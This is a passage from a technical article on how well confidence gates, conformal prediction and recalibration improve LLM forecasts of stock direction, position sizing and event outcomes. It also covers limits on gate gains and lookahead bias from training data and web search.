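Some error targets can't be met at a useful coverage, whatever rule sets the threshold. If the error rate without a gate is e and the target is a, even a gate that withholds only wrong answers must withhold at least (e − a)/(1 − a) of all answers. In the earlier example with 36 wrong answers in 100, a target of 10% means withholding at least 29% of the answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the general form of this limit. In one of its examples, a model with 72 billion parameters has a 24% error rate when it picks out names in text, so a gate must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reach 10%. Real gates have to withhold more because they also withhold some right answers.

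The input may also lack the information needed for a correct answer. Brom gave his models only a political claim and asked them to predict a fact-checker's rating of it on a six-level scale. At a target of 90%, no rule accepted any cases. Jev was right on only 45% of the 20 answers it was most confident about. Merging the six ratings into two, mostly false and mostly true, doesn't help someone who needs the exact rating, but it made a guarantee possible for some cases, since 95 to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were then right.

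Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set will contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The developer uses labelled cases to set the probability below which the system can leave an answer out. On the political claims, Brom's sets contained the right rating 89 to 91% of the time, but they included about four of the six ratings on average.

A guarantee that 90% of prediction sets contain the right direction can hold even if the system is often wrong when it picks a single direction. Suppose it returns the set "up or down" in 80 of 100 cases and a single direction in the other 20, of which 10 are right. If the price always moves, the sets contain the right answer in 90 cases, but the single directions are right only half the time. A gate that commits when the set contains only one direction therefore needs a separate bound on the accuracy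 of those commitments.

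## What have confidence gates achieved in forecasts of direction?

Market forecasts are a demanding test for confidence gates because prices already reflect most public news, which leaves the model little to predict. Each forecast is a direction, and the price shows within days whether it was right, so nobody has to grade it.

### Thresholds fitted on one year, tested on the next two

Singh and Rezaeimanesh fitted their thresholds on 15,034 cases from 2021 and tested them on 31,888 cases from 2022 and 2023. Each case was one stock on one day, with all of that day's headlines about it. The separate test period matters because apparent gains in return forecasts often disappear on new data, as *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) notes.

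The gate test used two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It covered stated confidence, three versions of token-probability confidence and, for Qwen only, the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. Each combination of model and measure ran once with company names visible and once with them masked, making 18 configurations.

Without a gate, the models predicted the next session's direction correctly in 50.3 to 51.8% of cases. The base rate was 53.8%, so always predicting the more common direction would have been more accurate. A gate could still have helped by selecting the few cases in which the headlines were informative, but none of the 18 thresholds tuned for accuracy reliably improved it in the test years, after a correction for testing 18 at once. Thresholds tuned for risk-adjusted return gave positive results in 15 of 18 configurations, but none of these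 results was reliable. The configurations were also far from independent, because they used only two models and the same headlines, so the 15 positive results are weaker evidence than they would be from independent trials.

The test could have missed a small gain. A gate that accepts a tenth of the test cases leaves about 3,200 predictions, and their accuracy would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points if they were independent. Stocks move together, so the real uncertainty is larger. A gain of two points could go unnoticed, but it would only raise the best accuracy to the base rate, which is below the 55% needed to break even in the earlier example, where a trade costs 0.1% and the stock moves by 1%.

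Earlier work also found no value in stated confidence. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week and state its confidence as a probability. Its confidence averaged 0.73, and adjusting the forecasts for confidence did not make them more accurate. It is unclear what the 0.73 refers to, but it can hardly be the chance that the whole ranking is right, because there are 3.6 million ways to rank ten stocks.

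GPT-4o's rankings also tended to be the opposite of what happened. The model predicted that recent winners would keep winning, but returns in the sample tended to reverse. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same reliance on recent returns in monthly forecasts for large US companies.

The model was better at judging how far a price might move than in which direction. Chen and colleagues asked it for ranges that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it 76.9% of the time. That is close to calibrated, although using the historical 10th and 90th percentiles would have given 79.0%. But calibrated ranges can still include both gains and losses, as −8% to +10% does. The model's expected returns averaged 2.2% a month, nearly twice the actual average of 1.15%.

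### "The top 10%" and "above 70"

A gate can accept a fixed share of cases, such as the most confident 10%, or every case above a fixed number, such as 70. Recalibration affects these two gates differently. Suppose a model's score for its chosen direction exceeds its score for the other direction by 5, 4 and 3 points for three stocks, and the developer then divides the scores by a temperature of 5:

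| Lead in score | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 64.6% |

A gate at "above 70" accepts all three stocks before the change and only one after it. A gate that accepts the most confident third picks the same stock both times, because the order does not change. To keep accepting the same stocks, the fixed threshold would have to be converted the same way, from 70 to about 54.

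Isotonic regression is a borderline case for ranking gates because it can merge several confidence levels into one, creating ties. Singh and Rezaeimanesh broke these ties using the original confidence, and their ranking gates accepted exactly the same cases before and after recalibration in all 18 configurations and at 20 different shares.

A threshold based on costs, by contrast, needs the probabilities themselves to be correct, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also points out. In the Nasdaq data, nearly all correct probabilities would be within a few points of 51%, so a rule requiring a direction at 70% or above would almost never apply. The raw token probabilities clustered at 97 to 98%, so the same rule would require a direction in nearly every case if it used them.

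A ranking gate that accepts the most confident 10% of cases will do so even when no case is good. It also needs other cases for comparison, so it can't be applied to a single case as it arrives. A developer can use past data to convert the 10% into a fixed confidence threshold, but the share of cases accepted will then drift if the model's confidences change.

### How much can a gate gain?

The limit that resolution sets on a gate's gain in accuracy takes only a few steps to derive. Let q be the success rate at a case's confidence level, s the overall success rate, and f the share of cases the gate accepts. Let A be 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a withheld one. The gain is the average of q − s over the accepted cases, which equals

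gain = (1/f) × average of (q − s)A over all cases.

Since q averages to s, the average on the right is the covariance of q and A. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. These are √RES for q, since the resolution RES is the variance of q, and √(f(1 − f)) for A. Therefore

gain ≤ √RES × √(f(1 − f)) / f = √(RES × (1 − f)/f).

In the 18 configurations that Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested, resolution was between 0.07% and 0.4% of the uncertainty term, which was about 0.249, so it ranged from about 0.0002 to 0.001. With an accepted share of 0.1, the limit is √(0.001 × 9), or about 9.5 percentage points, at the highest resolution and about 4 points at the lowest.

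A gate reaches this limit only if the success rate has two values, one for the accepted tenth of cases and one for the rest. If the success rate instead rises in a straight line from the least to the most confident case, a resolution of 0.001 gives the top tenth a gain of 4.9 points. If accuracy falls as confidence rises, the forecasts the gate accepts are less accurate than the full set.

Some of the measured resolution may also be noise. With ten equal bins and 31,888 cases, uninformative confidence scores would still show a resolution of about 0.00007 on average, which is a large part of the lowest values measured.

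The limit does little to constrain very selective gates. With a resolution of 0.001, it is about 3 points when the gate accepts half of the cases, but 31 points when it accepts a hundredth. Such a gate therefore has to be tested on data, but a hundredth of the Nasdaq test cases is only 319.

The signal later weakened. The resolution of five models' stated confidences fell from 0.17–0.19% of the uncertainty term in 2022 and 2023 to 0.04–0.08% in 2024 and 2025. This drop lowers the limit for a gate that accepts a tenth of the cases from more than 6 points to between 3 and 4.

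### When confidence sets the size of the position

A trader can also use confidence to decide how much to buy or sell. In a second experiment by Singh and Rezaeimanesh, nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters stated a confidence c, and a program made each position proportional to 2c − 1. A confidence of 90% gives 80% of a full position, 60% gives 20%, and 50% or less gives no position. If the confidence is calibrated, forcing the model to name a direction does little harm in this system, because a forced call at 52% gets only 4% of a full position.

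The program multiplied all sizes by a constant, the scale. The researchers chose it so that the portfolio's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return, would have been 5% in 2021. Recalibration changes the sizes, so the scale has to change too. If calls made with 90% confidence come true only 55% of the time, recalibration reduces their size from 0.8 to 0.1, and the old scale makes the whole portfolio far too small.

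To show this, they combined each set of confidences with each scale. These are the average volatilities in the test years:

| Confidence used | Scale fitted to stated confidence | Scale fitted to recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Recalibrated | 3.3% | 8.4% |

Recalibrating without refitting the scale cut the risk to a third. Even the matching pairs exceeded the 5% target, because a scale that fitted 2021 did not fit the following years. When the program used Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence, the model's risk was 2.3 to 2.8 times the intended level.

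The researchers compared the systems by certainty-equivalent return, which here is the yearly return minus 1.5 times its variance. A portfolio averaging the nine models returned 2.7% on this measure with stated confidence and 12.0% with recalibrated confidence, each with its own scale. The published gain is 9.2 points. Qwen2.5 7B alone gained 39.7 points, and without it the gain was 5.5 points.

Adaptive risk control removed most of this advantage. About once a month, a program compared the portfolio's recent volatility with the 5% target and adjusted the scale. The portfolio then earned 6.6% with stated confidence and 8.2% with recalibrated confidence. The difference of 1.6 points has a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.1, so it may be zero.

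Part of that drop reflects smaller positions, because adaptive control nearly halved the volatility. The Sharpe ratio adjusts for this by dividing return by volatility. Recalibration raised the ratio from 0.44 to 1.64 with the fixed scale and from 1.42 to 1.86 with the adaptive one. The gain with the adaptive scale was more than a third of the gain with the fixed scale, compared with about a sixth when measured in percentage points.

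It is also doubtful how much of the original 9.2-point gain came from better information about which calls were right. The researchers refitted the system 300 times on shuffled outcomes, which removes any link between confidence and success. The real gain exceeded the typical gain on shuffled outcomes by only 3.6 points, so more than half of it appeared even without that link. Nearly all of the gain came from 2022. In a later test with five models and yearly refitting through 2025, the gain was between 0.7 and 1.5 points, depending on which of three recalibration methods was used, and none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

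Position size is better based on expected payoff and variance than on the probability of being right. Suppose a position has an expected payoff m and a variance v per unit, and the trader values a position of size h at hm − (λ/2)vh², where λ measures aversion to risk. Setting the slope to zero gives the best size, m/(λv). A call that is right 60% of the time, gains 1% when right and loses 2% when wrong has an expected payoff of −0.2%, so the trader should not take it even if the 60% is perfectly calibrated.

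### A threshold that was best in the middle

In *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making*, Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) used a gate one step earlier, to choose a portfolio program's objective. On each of 61 dates, a simple classifier proposed one of three objectives: high return, low risk of loss, or a good balance of return and risk. The confidence measure was the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities, not one stated by a language model. If the gap was below the threshold, the system defaulted to low risk of loss.

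| Threshold | Dates on which the system used the fallback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.549 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.563 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.544 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 0.516 |

Always using the fallback scored 0.524, so the gate at 0.2 did better than trusting every proposal or trusting none. At a threshold of 0.4, the system followed only the most confident quarter of the proposals and scored slightly below the fallback alone. Those proposals were therefore a little worse than the fallback, and the improvement at 0.2 came from proposals with a gap between 0.2 and 0.4. The table therefore doesn't show that higher confidence meant better proposals.

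The evidence for any particular threshold is weak. The dates are two weeks apart and each outcome covers six months, so the 61 dates span fewer than six separate periods. The threshold of 0.2 has not been confirmed as the best choice on any other dates. The score is also hard to interpret. Its published definition is the share of dates on which the chosen objective came within 0.02 of the best one. Picking the best objective in hindsight should then score 1, but Sakurai and colleagues report 0.615.

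### Numbers instead of headlines

Brom gave Jev and Laya series of numbers instead of text. The series came from the M3 competition, a forecasting contest with monthly data from many fields, including finance. The models saw the last 24 values and had to decide whether the next value would be higher than the last. They made 1,800 such decisions on 150 series:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on its 100 most confident decisions |
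|---|---|---|
| Always "rise" | 52.2% | – |
| Jev | 54.0% | 76% |
| Laya as released | 47.6% | 56% |
| Laya, further trained | 52.2% | 60% |
| Exponential smoothing | 67.3% | 88% |

Neither model predicted direction better than a constant answer. The 95% interval for Jev's accuracy, 51.4 to 56.8%, includes the 52.2% achieved by always answering "rise". Laya almost always gave the same answer, predicting no rise in 99.7% of decisions as released and a rise in all of them after further training. Exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that gives recent values more weight, did far better than both.

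Jev's confidence still seems to carry some information, since its 100 most confident decisions were right 76% of the time. This is a gain of 22 points at a coverage of 5.6%, and the limit on a gate's gain implies that it requires a resolution of at least 0.0028, nearly three times the highest value in the Nasdaq data. So a gate may help even when a model's overall accuracy is no better than that of a constant answer. The size of the benefit here is uncertain because the 100 decisions may include several from the same series, and a constant answer might also do well on them.

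Brom also applied gates to exponential smoothing, using all 1,428 monthly series and a target of 70% accuracy in each of 24 test months. Thresholds calibrated on pooled data from several earlier months missed the target in 33 to 50% of the test months. Gates that tracked each confidence level separately, and accepted only levels expected to reach 70%, never missed the target, but they accepted only 28 to 38% of the decisions, compared with 76 to 83% for the thresholds.

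Confidence gates can also work on market prices over very short periods. *UQ-LOB* (2026) used order books, which list the outstanding offers to buy and sell, to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next few seconds. The model was built for this task and is not a language model. For five-second predictions of the bitcoin price in dollars, accuracy rose from about 48% across all predictions to 68% for the most confident tenth. A difference this large requires a resolution of at least 0.0044.

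Gating changes the mix of rising, falling and flat prices, which may account for some of this gain. But a score that counts only the "up" and "down" classes also improved, from 0.45 to 0.56 across seven assets. The failure of the gates on Nasdaq news is therefore probably due more to those models and headlines than to gating itself.

### Event forecasts and the market price

By contrast, language models have some skill at forecasting events such as elections, sports matches and interest-rate decisions. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, used 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts on such events. They saved web search results every two days while the questions were open. Four models, all released before the questions opened, later made forecasts from these results.

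In their last forecasts before the event, the four models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244. The market price scored 0.176, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models' average forecast was about as well calibrated as the market but had only about half the resolution, so recalibration would do little for these models. Where they trailed the market most, a language model judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the search had missed as to misreading.

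Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four models, was badly calibrated at the low end. When it gave an event a probability of about 5%, the event happened 38% of the time. A must-commit rule at 90% would have required a "no" in all of these cases, and only 62% of those answers would have been right.

Tao and colleagues also tested a gate based on disagreement with the market. The rule was to buy one dollar's worth of the side a model favoured whenever the model's probability and the price differed by more than 5 points. Selling at the next forecast date lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, depending on the model, and the loss was statistically clear for three of the four models. Prices tended to move further away from the model's forecast. Apparently, a large gap was more often a sign that the model had missed something than a chance to profit.

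Other tests in which the models had no access to later information also found no advantage over the market. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions and could not beat the market, but they differed sharply in calibration and in how carefully they bet. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), the agents' trades did no better than buying a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The stocks the agents sold beat an S&P 500 index fund by 0.32% over the next five days.

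The resolution of an event forecast measures how much the frequency of the event varies with its stated probability, whereas a gate needs correctness to vary with confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without search results. On the more recent questions, Anthropic's Opus had a resolution of 0.034. This is more than 30 times the highest value in the Nasdaq data, but the two are not directly comparable because the Nasdaq values measure how much correctness varies with confidence.

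Suppose a calibrated model gives half of all events a probability of 5% and the other half 95%. Events in the two halves happen at very different rates, so the forecast's resolution is 0.45², or about 0.20. But the answer the model favours is right 95% of the time in both halves. Its confidence in that answer is always 95%, so the confidence has no resolution and a gate can't use it to select a more accurate subset of answers.

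### Training data that contains the outcomes

Tests on past events can make a model look better than it is. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after news of a loan to make drug ingredients. If a model was trained on later text, its training data probably include both the announcement and the reports about the share price. If it answers "up" to the headline, it may be recalling the outcome.

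Memorized outcomes could distort tests of confidence gates even more than tests of average accuracy. A model is likely to be most confident about events whose outcomes it has memorized, so the gate would select those cases, and the apparent gain would disappear on new events.

*DatedGPT* (2026) measured the general effect by comparing models trained only on text from before the test period with models from the same families trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another. One family with weak results overall did not show this pattern.

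All nine models in the position-sizing experiment were released after the 2022–2023 test period. Masking the company names hardly changed the gain, which suggests that the models were not relying on memorized information about particular companies, but they could still have learned in training how the overall market moved in 2022. This possibility strengthens the finding that the gates brought no reliable improvement, because memorized outcomes should have made confidence more useful.

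Questions that test a model's forecasts have to settle after its training data ends. Li and colleagues treat questions that settled from 30 June 2025 onward as meeting this condition for all four Claude models they tested. But they list January 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so about 480 of the 1,152 such questions it answered had settled before its training data ended.

Web search can also reveal outcomes, even to a model whose training data ends early enough. After 60 of their questions had settled, Tao and colleagues repeated the searches on three services that could filter by date, and asked for only pages from before the forecast date. The results still all but stated the outcome for 43 to 92% of the questions, partly because websites update pages without changing the date, for instance when a match preview becomes a match report. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score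 of 0.080 with one service's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with results saved before the event. A developer can avoid both problems by recording the model's answers and confidences before the outcome is known and scoring them afterwards.
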